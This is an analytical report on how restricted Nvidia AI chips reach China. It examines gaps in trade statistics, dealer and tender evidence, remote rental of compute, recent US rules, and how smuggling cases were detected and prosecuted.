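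A trade code also covers only the finished product, not the components inside it. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the Washington think tank AEI, estimates that the United States needs to import about 15% of the world's chip production. Yet the country reported only $40 billion of chip imports in 2023, or 3% of the world total. Many of the missing chips arrive inside phones and computers, which have their own codes. An analyst who searched only the chip codes for Nvidia's products would miss most of them for the same reason.

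### Two records of the same trade

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' statistics, but the values rarely match exactly, because exporters usually report the price at the port of departure and importers add freight and insurance. Peters's Council on Foreign Relations post, *China's Customs-BOP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, gives an idea of the normal range. From 2010 to 2019, US figures for imports from China were on average about 14% higher than China's figures for exports to the United States. In 2024, the discrepancies for nine of China's trading partners, including Malaysia, totaled about $10 billion on $640 billion of Chinese exports, or less than 2%.

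The server figures are much further apart. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which Epoch AI published on 17 September 2026, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Gaps tend to be larger for single products than for total trade, because a shipment that one country files under servers and the other under parts doesn't affect the total. Even so, a sixfold difference is far outside the range that Peters found.

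China's import figure is probably a better guide to what arrived than Malaysia's export figure, because the importer has little to hide under Chinese law. Some Chinese companies overstate import prices to get money out of the country despite its capital controls, which would inflate China's figure. But a company in Malaysia that is breaking American rules has a much more direct reason to keep its exports out of the record.

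### Innocent explanations for the gap

Freight and insurance explain very little of the $3.2 billion. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms, so flying it to China at $10 a kilogram would cost about $1,300, less than half a percent of a $280,000 price. Even if freight and insurance added 10% to the value of every shipment, they would account for only about $350 million.

A more serious problem, as Nanos and colleagues noted, is that China lists imports by the country where they were made. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, who resells them to a Chinese bank. Malaysia records an export to Singapore, and China records an import from Malaysia. The gap grows even though nobody has lied or broken a rule.

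Malaysia makes enough servers to affect the gap. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has been mass-producing server racks in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, since 2023. Super Micro's new plant there began shipping at the end of 2024 and can make up to 5,000 racks a month. If a rack of 20 ordinary servers sells for $200,000, the plant's full monthly output would be worth $1 billion. About an eighth of that would fill the gap, which averages $133 million a month. But the plant may make less than its capacity, it was shipping for only about half of the period, and much of its output presumably goes to customers outside China.

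Some of the servers could have contained AI chips that were legal to sell to China at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the American ban of April 2025. If Malaysian factories had built a fifth of these H20s into servers and sold the servers through Hong Kong or Singapore, they would account for the whole gap.

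The rule on origin can also hide smuggling. Prosecutors say that Super Micro assembled many of Company-1's servers in the United States. An importer in Shenzhen who declared their origin correctly would have added them to China's imports from the United States, even if they had come through Malaysia. Smuggled servers therefore widen the Malaysian gap only if they were assembled in Malaysia, or if the importer declared the country on the latest air waybill as their origin. The $3.2 billion could consist largely of lawful servers while billions of dollars' worth of smuggled ones appear elsewhere in China's statistics.

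Goods in free zones raise a similar difficulty. Trade statistics generally leave out cargo that only changes planes, so Malaysia may have no export entry for a Taiwanese server that changed planes at Kuala Lumpur airport. That would help explain the gap only if China recorded the server as Malaysian.

Misclassification could explain the whole gap between export and import figures. An exporter can declare a baseboard as computer parts in good faith, while the importer, who receives it with a chassis and power supplies, declares a server. A smuggler can also choose the wrong code on purpose. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the 30 servers Malaysian customs seized in October were listed as "electric components". Officials believe the same syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts, including the one in June involving 72 servers.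 If the October shipment had got through, Malaysia might have recorded no servers leaving while China recorded 30 arriving.

Malaysia's other electronics exports are large enough to hide such shipments. Xinhua's *Malaysia's trade surplus hits record high in first 5 months* (2026) reports electrical and electronics exports of 382.89 billion ringgit for January to May 2026, up 39.7% on a year earlier. That implies about $13 billion a month in early 2025. An extra $133 million a month under the wrong code would have been 1% of that total.

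Three comparisons would narrow the possibilities. Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would show whether enough machines went there to explain China's figure. If Malaysia recorded about $3 billion more in exports of computer parts to China than China recorded in imports, the likely explanation would be misclassification, whether honest or deliberate. The most informative check is the average price per machine, which can be calculated because Chinese customs count units as well as value. An average of $8,000 would suggest office servers, and $300,000 would suggest AI servers.

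The gap's history and Malaysian law also matter. A gap that already existed in 2021 could not have begun with the chip controls. *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (The Diplomat, June 2025) pointed out that Malaysia did not list Nvidia-powered servers as controlled items under its Strategic Trade Act. So until the permit rule of July 2025, an exporter had less reason to deceive Malaysian customs, though the US could still ask Malaysia for its records.

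Smuggling could plausibly explain part of the gap, because prosecutors have described shipments through Malaysia to China in the same years. Juniewicz's wording, "consistent with", is about as strong as the two totals support. The analysis appeared almost nine months after the last servers it covered had arrived, too late to help stop those shipments. A government that ran the same comparison every month could have noticed the gap while it was still growing.

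### How many chips the gap could represent

If smuggled AI servers made up the entire gap, the number of chips would depend on the price per server, which differs by more than a factor of two across the known cases.

| Price of an eight-chip server | Where the price comes from | Servers in $3.2 billion | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | Malaysian seizure, June 2026 | 17,800 | 142,000 |
| $200,000 | Epoch AI's figures for the Singapore cases | 16,000 | 128,000 |
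| $280,000 | Greg Lui case | 11,400 | 91,000 |
| $407,000 | Malaysian seizure, October 2026 | 7,900 | 63,000 |
| $560,000 | Lui price, doubled for black-market resale | 5,700 | 46,000 |

The last row is included because a Chinese importer may declare the price it actually paid. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. That markup could also explain part of the gap, if the exporter declared the original price and the importer declared the black-market price. But even doubling Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion leaves $2.6 billion unexplained.

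Fewer chips can supply more computing capacity. If the servers at $407,000 each contained B200s, each equivalent to more than two H100s, the 63,000 chips would supply over 126,000 H100e. At $280,000 per server, the 91,000 chips would supply 91,000 H100e if they were H100s. All of these figures shrink in proportion if part of the gap has an innocent explanation. If half of the gap is ordinary servers, the range in the table falls to between 23,000 and 71,000 chips.

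### Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia

A year before Epoch AI's analysis, analysts had noticed a surge in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*, which credits Lennart Heim with spotting the figure. Exports rose to $2.74 billion in April, and TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives a total of $6.45 billion for the first four months of the year.

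The headlines made the data sound more precise than it was. TrendForce and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* both took the April figure from a post on X and called the goods GPUs. The March figure, which also comes from Taiwan's trade administration, is for computer systems. Some of the growth rates are also nearly meaningless. Shipments in March 2025 were up about 55,000% on March 2023, when Taiwan sent Malaysia only $3.4 million of these goods, roughly the price of a dozen AI servers.

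AI servers were still very probably behind most of the increase. Laptop purchases in Malaysia did not suddenly grow hundreds of times over, and few other computers are expensive enough to add billions of dollars in a few months. It is harder to tell whether the servers stayed in Malaysia.

Malaysia had data centre capacity for the servers. The Diplomat puts the country's capacity in mid-2025 at about 1.3 gigawatts, with another 3 gigawatts under development. At $280,000 each, $6.45 billion would buy 23,000 servers, which would draw about 230 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling. That is less than a tenth of the capacity under development. Not all of the new sites would have been ready by April, and existing tenants were using much of the 1.3 gigawatts, but the electricity figures don't show that the servers must have gone elsewhere.

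Investment in Malaysia's data centres had also been rising. The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China* reports that they attracted more than $25 billion in 18 months. Buyers also had a reason to hurry that spring, because the AI Diffusion Rule, due to take effect in May, would have limited how many chips Malaysia could import. Some of the equipment may have gone to the factories in Johor to be assembled into racks for export.

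The Malaysian government denied claims of chip smuggling from the start. The trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in February that the country firmly adhered to its Strategic Trade Act (WorldECR, *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments*, 2025). If the act did not cover Nvidia servers, complying with it would not have kept them out of China. Zafrul later told the Financial Times that American officials wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips to the country. The government also set up a task force on its data centres.

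Taiwan's figures set a rough ceiling on how much could have been diverted along this route, since nobody can send on more servers than arrived. They cannot show how much of the $6.45 billion went to large American cloud companies and how much to businesses like Megaspeed. To work that out, an investigator would need the importers' names, which Malaysian customs has but the monthly totals leave out.

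### Chips billed to Singapore and delivered elsewhere

Singapore came under suspicion because Nvidia's accounts attributed nearly 18% of the company's sales to the city. That share of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025 would be about $23 billion. An outsider who assumed that the chips behind those sales were delivered to Singapore could easily conclude that most of them had gone on to China.

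In February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Singapore's parliament that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne. That would be under $1.3 billion a year. The rest of the sales billed to Singapore involved no shipment into the country, so counting all billed sales as deliveries would overstate deliveries by a factor of about 18. Nvidia's statement that the delivered share was below 2% is consistent with the minister's figure.

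If an American company orders machines for a data centre in Tokyo through its regional finance office in Singapore, Nvidia's accounts list the sale under Singapore, while customs records show goods moving from Taiwan to Japan. Suspicion of Singapore was already high when Tan spoke. In January, US lawmakers had singled out Singapore when they urged the White House to impose strict licensing on countries that would not crack down on shipments to China.

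Tan's figure does not rule out smuggling through the city. Epoch AI values the servers in the Aperia case at about $250 million and those linked to Li Ming at $140 million. Together that is 0.3% of Nvidia's annual revenue, so both alleged schemes would fit within the "less than 1%". The servers may not even count among Nvidia's deliveries to the city, because Dell and Super Micro supplied them. If Nvidia had delivered the chips to a server factory in Taiwan or the United States, its records would show that factory as the destination.

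### Fifty individual shipments

Some countries' customs records are available shipment by shipment, usually from companies that buy and resell them. The records can name the sender and recipient and describe the goods. C4ADS used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million.

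The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one AI server. At $35,000 per chip, all 50 shipments would come to fewer than 400 chips. They would make up only 0.4% of the $3.2 billion Malaysian gap, but the evidence for them is much better because the gap doesn't identify any companies to contact. With a shipment record, an investigator can look up the companies, ask them for the invoice and find out whether they have shipped anything else.

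C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly named, such as "H100", and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. This method would have missed the boards that Operation Gatekeeper's smugglers declared as adapters. Larger operations had more reason to disguise their goods, so the 50 shipments may come mainly from traders who were careless or who did not expect a Vietnamese or Indian customs officer to care about an American rule.

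The choice of countries may also reflect which records are for sale. A country whose customs service releases no shipment records would not appear on such a list, however many chips passed through it. Vietnam and India do appear, though they are rarely mentioned in the prosecutions, which suggests that investigators have been missing some routes.

Both kinds of data are less useful for tracing chips through Hong Kong. Peters left it out of his comparison of trading partners because so much of China's trade there consists of re-exports. AEI adds that United Nations statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, so a chip that travels from one to the other is counted as an export again. If a smuggler openly declared a server for Hong Kong, the shipment would create no gap between Malaysia's records and Hong Kong's, even though US law treats a server sent there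 as exported to China.

### Epoch AI's database of chip imports

On 27 October 2026 Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz released a database that estimates where the world's AI chips have gone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, it combines customs records with data on domestic production, because customs records alone would miss Huawei chips made and installed in China. The database estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

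These estimates are most reliable for large shares. If a few hundred thousand chips were assigned to the wrong country in customs records, the American share would hardly change, but the figure for Malaysia or Singapore could be badly wrong. Re-exports are one source of error, since a server that lands in Singapore and then moves to Malaysia is recorded as an import twice. Mexico poses the same problem on a larger scale. *Trade in AI-Related Products* finds that Mexico is a key market for both American imports and American exports of AI equipment, so the same chips may cross the border more than once before they end up in a finished server.

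Analysts also have to estimate what share of the trade under code 8471.50 consists of AI servers and what each server cost, which adds further uncertainty. If they assumed that AI servers made up 80% of a country's imports under that code when the true share was 60%, they would overstate its AI chips by a third. The error would probably be larger for a country that also makes or resells ordinary servers, as Malaysia does.

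Smuggled chips are the hardest to locate. If a company imports servers into Malaysia openly and flies them out labeled as computer components, customs records will still place them in Malaysia. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling equals about 3% of the world's computing capacity, so counting all of those chips in the wrong country would lower China's measured share from 13% to 10%.

Even with perfect customs records, a database would assign chips to countries by location, so a server in Johor that a Beijing company rents around the clock would count towards Malaysia's share.

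## Finding out who uses the chips

Customs records can show which country a server went to, but not who uses it. To find users inside China, journalists have questioned dealers and researchers have read public tenders. Chinese companies also use AI chips outside China by renting them from foreign data centres under private contracts.

### What dealers in China told reporters

Dealers in China can advertise restricted chips openly because selling them is legal there. Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024) cites a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that more than 70 distributors were offering what they said were Nvidia products. Buyers could usually get the chips within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for about $300,000. Epoch AI notes that the Journal was in direct contact with 25 of the distributors and that many sellers handled dozens of chips a month.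 The Journal also found a Chinese student who had earned $600 for carrying six chips through Singapore customs. These quantities could supply a research institute or a start-up, but not a large technology company.

A month later, the New York Times described much bigger deals. Swanson and Fu's *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* drew on more than 85 interviews with current and former US officials, executives and analysts, and on corporate records and visits to companies in three Chinese cities. A vendor in a Shenzhen electronics market said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. Another businessman said he had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 Nvidia chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging the delivery for $103 million. That is about $50,000 per chip, roughly twice what Epoch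 AI estimates the server maker charged.

A dealer who sold 50 chips a month would need more than three years to match that one shipment. The number of dealers is therefore a poor guide to the size of the market. Counting them can understate it, because a few large dealers may handle most of the chips, or overstate it, because several stallholders may be offering the same wholesaler's servers and some advertisers may have no stock.

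The Financial Times had stronger evidence in July 2025, when it reported that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (Singh, 2025), a Reuters article, lists the newspaper's sources as sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals. The sellers came from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Anhui provinces and offered B200s, H100s and H200s. Reuters could not verify the report.

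A contract is better evidence than a stallholder's claim because it gives a price and a quantity, but a dealer can sign one and then fail to deliver. According to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025), the contracts showed shipments "estimated to be more than" $1 billion. Epoch AI converts this into about 24,000 chips, more than half of them B200s. One seller, Gate of the Era, reportedly accounted for almost $400 million, so this market too seems to have depended on a few big dealers.

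Some of these chips may have been in the $510 million worth of servers that, according to the Super Micro indictment, went to China at about the time dealers began selling B200s. Epoch AI, which uses reports about dealers as one input to its estimate of total smuggling, says the overlap is unknown. Adding the two sums may count the same servers twice, first when they left the supply chain and again when they reached the market.

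In 2024 Nvidia's spokesman John Rizzo told the New York Times that the company complied with US export controls and expected its customers to do the same. He said that Nvidia "cannot track products after they are sold" but would act if it found that a customer was breaking the rules. In 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that building data centres with smuggled products was technically and financially inefficient, because Nvidia supports only authorised products. That may well be true, and it is a reason not to buy smuggled chips, but it does not address whether people bought them. PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion* quotes the Financial Times as finding no evidence that Nvidia took part in the sales or knew of them.

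Dealers are much less useful for identifying users. The dealers in the Financial Times report sold to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI companies, so there are at least two more businesses between the dealer and the person training a model. Epoch AI quotes an account that identifies at least the type of buyer. In it, a broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation on site.

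### Restricted chips in public tenders

Chinese universities, state institutes and army units publish notices of what they want to buy. When they award a contract, they may also publish the supplier and the price. These notices name the buyer, which dealers rarely do, and often give the purpose of the purchase.

C4ADS (2024) reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for the New York Times investigation. It identified 12 state-affiliated buyers that had purchased restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 controls. Some of the organisations in the documents were on the US Entity List because of their support for China's military. Foreign organisations on this list need a licence to receive American goods. C4ADS also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted chips from Taiwan and had sent similar hardware to a recipient in Beijing.

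In its later review, which covered 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, C4ADS found at least 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven servers. They were worth 11.9 million yuan ($1.7 million). This count is nearly useless as a measure of the trade, because C4ADS could count only the chips that the documents name, and universities often bundle a few chips into a large contract with many other products.

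A small public contract can be good evidence that a supply route exists. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, awarded a contract that included four A100s to a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Nobody would set up front companies and forge shipping papers to deliver four chips. A local reseller can fill such an order only if someone else has already brought chips into the country and is selling them in small lots. One delivery is enough to show this, provided that nobody could have lawfully exported the chip to China.

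In April 2024, Reuters reported that 11 little-known Chinese retailers had supplied restricted Nvidia chips through tenders to buyers such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hubei Earthquake Administration. Nvidia responded that the products had been exported and widely available before the restrictions, and were a negligible fraction of its worldwide sales. Reuters could not determine whether the retailers had used stock from before the restrictions. Nvidia's explanation is stronger for some chips than for others.

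| Buyer | Chips | Stage | Could the chips have entered China lawfully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | 4 A100s | Contract awarded | Yes, before October 2022 |
| Shanghai Maritime University | 2 A800s and 10 RTX 4090 gaming cards | Tender, no award yet | Yes, before late 2023 |
| Air Force Medical University, Xi'an | 8 H200s | Tender of August 2025 | Not at the time of the tender |

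The four A100s could therefore have sat in a warehouse since 2022 or come second-hand from another Chinese data centre. But old stock is unlikely to explain all 56 chips. They cost about $30,000 each on average, more than the $22,500 per H100 that the main buyer in Operation Gatekeeper paid, so some were probably newer and more powerful than the A100.

The H200 tender, which Reuters found in a separate review, avoids the problem of old stock but proves only that the university wanted the chips. The university, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), planned to use them for medical AI and biosurveillance research. Shanghai Kezhan's loan filing, by contrast, listed H200 servers that the company said it already had. Together, the filing and the guilty plea in Operation Gatekeeper leave little doubt that a smuggling route existed.

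*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, analysed a larger set of records, more than 3,800 from Chinese military and government procurement, and traced 374 companies involved in the purchases. Military units tried about 500 times to get Nvidia hardware, according to a New York Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware. Some of these units work on simulated nuclear explosions, war games and cyberattacks. The records run from 2019 to 2025, so some of the requests were made before the export controls, and a request is weaker evidence than a delivery.

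Costello found that the controls had caused friction and shortages without stopping the military from getting the chips. He also found that records often disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese server systems, so a search for Nvidia's product names would miss them. One of the contracts C4ADS published, from Peking University's Health Science Centre, lists a Huawei server and an Nvidia network switch but no AI chip by name. The contract alone doesn't show whether the server contains American chips or only Chinese ones.

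Private companies don't have to publish tenders, so the developers that probably need the most chips are largely missing from tender records. Public evidence about them comes mostly from leaks, loan filings and prosecutions abroad.

### The DeepSeek allegations

DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that released its R1 chatbot in January 2025, is the best-known developer accused of using smuggled chips. Singapore's media linked it to the fraud cases over Dell and Super Micro servers, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). But Singapore could not trace the servers beyond Malaysia, so the link remains unproven.

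In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* made a more specific allegation. It cited six unnamed people who said that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Smugglers had supposedly first sent servers containing the chips to data centres in countries that could lawfully buy them. According to Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers waited until server companies had inspected the equipment there, then took it apart and shipped it to China.

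Nvidia called the report "far-fetched". In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about "phantom data centers" built to deceive Nvidia and its partners. It also told Bloomberg that it follows up on any report of smuggling, according to The Decoder.

Six sources make the story more credible than one would, but readers cannot judge how much each of them knew first-hand. Nvidia's reply is also limited as evidence, because if the story is true, Nvidia and the server makers were deceived and would be expected to lack evidence of the scheme. The alleged scheme is feasible, and simpler than the one alleged in the Super Micro case, since the inspectors would have seen real servers and nobody would have needed to build replicas. Inspectors would probably have exposed it by returning a few months later with the same list of serial numbers.

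DeepSeek also had a lawful alternative, since Chinese companies could still rent Blackwell chips abroad in December 2025. That makes smuggling somewhat less necessary but does not refute the allegation. A developer may still smuggle chips because it wants to keep its data and models on its own machines, or because it fears that the United States will block rentals, as it partly did eleven months later.

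### Why renting abroad was legal

US export controls apply when goods, software or technology move. When a company rents computing power, it sends data to the data centre and gets results back, but the chips stay where they are. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that a BIS advisory opinion in January 2009 found that providing computing capacity this way was not subject to its rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Chinese customers could therefore rent computing power, although companies on sanctions lists and certain uses remained off limits.

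As a result, an exporter needed a US licence to sell a thousand H100s to a Chinese company for its own data centre in Jakarta, but generally did not need one to sell them to an Indonesian company that would rent them all to the same Chinese company.

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rented chips in this way. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, found that the start-up had access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in 32 server racks owned by an Indonesian firm. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, and the arrangement was legal at the time. An inspector would have found every chip in the declared country, with the declared owner.

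Even the US government had only a partial view of these rentals. In August 2026, nearly four years after the chip controls began, a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese AI model Kimi K3 prompted the review.

### What changed in November 2026

Large rentals of AI chips now generally need a licence. Chinese companies expected tighter rules and hurried to secure capacity abroad (International Business Times, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas*, 12 November 2026). The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on the subject, the Remote Access Security Act. Four days after that article appeared, BIS released its own rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written (Stan, *US curbs China's remote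 access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, so it does not cover a Chinese start-up that rents 200 from a data centre with no other Chinese customers. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips, each equivalent to more than two H100s, are about six times the threshold. The Indonesian owner would need a licence to keep supplying them unless an exemption applies. BIS could grant one, because it will review applications case by case.

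The rule also covers data centres that find Chinese customers later. Suppose a Thai cloud company buys 2,000 H100s for a local bank, loses the contract and rents the chips to a firm in Hangzhou. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies to this change of use even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original export. The exporter may have told the truth about the first user, and the Thai company would then have to apply for a licence.

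The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre has to look beyond the tenant named in its contract. That tenant may be a cloud company that rents the chips out again, perhaps to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. They face the same difficulty as a server maker screening a new buyer, and a data centre can also change tenants without moving any machines.

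### Malaysia's data centres and their tenants

Fortune, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data for building AI models in data centres there. They planned to take the finished models back to China. The plan involved no chip shipments, so no chip export declaration could have revealed what they were doing.

Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law. It said data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions, but that getting around export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry said Beijing required Chinese companies to follow local laws and opposed pressure on other countries to restrict their cooperation with China. As reported, the engineers' work looks more like a lawful rental than smuggling, unless the customer was a company that US rules barred.

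Such customers may be a large part of the business. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Much of that 700 megawatts surely runs websites, storage and other ordinary computing, but even a tenth of it could power 7,000 eight-chip H100 servers at 10 kilowatts each, or 56,000 chips.

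Nobody can check the industry's estimate against official records, because Malaysian regulations do not require data centres to disclose their end users. The phrase "serves the Chinese market" could describe a Chinese company training a model or a Malaysian one selling services to customers in China. Even investors have trouble finding out who the tenants are. YTL Power, whose data centre arm is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost an eighth of its market value in the week of 10 November 2026 as shareholders tried to work out how much of its business came from Megaspeed.

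Teoh reports that Nvidia also requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. The cap stops a partner from working mainly for Chinese clients, but one with 10,000 H100s could still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new US threshold.

It is also unclear how strictly partners observe the cap. If half of the country's Nvidia capacity served China and every operator were a partner, the average operator would be slightly over the limit. The industry's estimate is too rough to prove a breach, and it includes operators that are not Nvidia partners and equipment that Nvidia did not make. To enforce the cap, Nvidia would need to see each partner's contracts and measure how much computing each customer used.

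### Why location does not settle the matter

An inspector who found all of Megaspeed's chips in Malaysia would still not know who the company's customers were. Chips that could report their own location would not solve this problem, because a server in Johor could train a model for a company in Beijing one day and handle payments for a Malaysian bank the next without moving.

Inside China, too, a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Costello found that military buyers increasingly turned to companies that rent out computing power. Reuters reported that the cyberspace security school of Beihang University, which is under US sanctions and has a history of defence research, sought a supplier that could rent it H200-level computing power. That supplier's chips might be in a commercial data centre that also serves a hospital and a video game company. For H200s that enter China under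 licence, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register makes the buyer responsible for screening out unauthorised remote users, so the US government is again relying on a company that makes money by renting out the chips.

Rental contracts, payment records and logs of who ran which job would identify the users. Data centre operators hold most of these records, and a government with authority over the operators can demand them. The licence applications due by mid-February 2027 should give BIS its first systematic list of large Chinese tenants abroad, though only from operators that choose to apply.

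## How the cases came to light and what governments told each other

Investigators must know whom to ask before they can demand a data centre's contracts or a dealer's bank records. In the known smuggling cases, the first lead came from customs officers, compliance staff or informants, often after many of the chips had shipped. Governments did not always share their leads with each other.

### The first signal in each case

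The US Departments of Commerce and Justice said in November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The table covers the main American cases and those in Singapore and Taiwan. For each case, it gives the earliest signal on record, though investigators may have had earlier ones they have not disclosed. Alan Hao Hsu in Operation Gatekeeper and Ting-Wei Sun in the Super Micro case have pleaded guilty, but most of the other entries rest on allegations.

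| Case | Conduct began | Earliest known signal | Charges | Chips gone by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Customs check, December 2024; a failed end-use check, date unknown | August 2025 | Unknown; worth "tens of millions" of dollars |
| Two Thai orders | May 2023 | Reviews by the seller and chip manufacturer, early 2024 | March 2026 | None known |
| EarthMade | 2023 | Unknown | October 2026 | About 8,000, estimated from $300 million |
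| Janford Realtor | September 2023 | Unknown | November 2025 | 400 |
| Super Micro and Company-1 | October 2023 | Vendor audit, October 2024 | March 2026 | 10,000 to 15,000 in spring 2025; others unknown |
| Aperia, Singapore | November 2023 | Anonymous tip, by February 2025 | February 2025 | About 7,300 resold, if eight per server; location unknown |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 | Detention in Atlanta, February 2025; tip, May 2025 | Public in December 2025 | Up to 480, plus an unknown number of relabelled chips |
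| Keelung, Taiwan | Unknown | Customs check, date unknown | August 2026 | About 590 |
| Megaspeed | Unknown | US "proactive monitoring", 2024 | None against the company | Unknown |

In the seven cases with a known starting date, the median time from the start of the conduct to public charges was 29 months, longer than Nvidia usually takes to release a new generation of chips. The starting date for the Super Micro case comes from China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), which cites the indictment.

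Routine checks produced the earliest known signal in at least four of the nine cases. In the ALX case, US customs checked the December 2024 shipment, according to court documents seen by the BBC. The documents also describe a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million, on which ALX allegedly told Super Micro the goods were for a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer there could not verify that the chips had arrived, and the customer did not exist at the listed address. At $30,000 per chip, the invoice would cover about 950 H100s, though it may have included cheaper products.

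If that officer's check took place soon after the sale, American officials had a strong warning a year or more before the December 2024 shipment. If investigators requested it after that shipment, it only confirmed what they already suspected. Anyone who had visited the customer's address before the sale could have raised the alarm in time. Nvidia said that even small exporters face thorough scrutiny, and Super Micro said it was committed to complying with export controls.

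Routine checks usually gave investigators a reason for doubt, but the doubt was easy to explain away. Super Micro soon lifted the pause that followed its October 2024 audit of Company-1, and BIS did not ask for a lasting hold until ten months later.

The two known tips led to faster action. In Singapore, police raided 22 locations after an anonymous tip. In Operation Gatekeeper, BIS had an undercover agent in the New Jersey warehouse two days after learning of the pallets there. An informant can say where the goods are and what is wrong with them, while a customs officer or auditor may have only an odd invoice.

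The United States could get more tips by paying for them. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes a reward programme modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. A warehouse worker or compliance officer could earn $10 million from a $100 million penalty. But the reward depends on the government collecting the penalty, so the programme would work better against an established server maker than against a shell company with no money.

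Seized messages were some of the best evidence in the ALX and Thai cases, but investigators normally need grounds for suspicion before they can seize messages. Journalists did not supply the first known signal in any of these cases either. Public scrutiny of Megaspeed began in October 2025, after the Commerce Department had opened its investigation. The department attributes that investigation to "proactive monitoring" but has not said what it was monitoring, so outsiders cannot judge whether the same method would catch other companies.

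### How much BIS can check

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the bureau's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The unit had received $87 million the year before, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

Kessler said his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was asking for a larger budget at the time, with $301 million and 669 positions for 2027. The request for the whole bureau was $450 million, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq.

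BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). By July 2026 it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. The Heritage Foundation's undated article *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes a single officer as responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, though that may have changed as BIS sent more people abroad.

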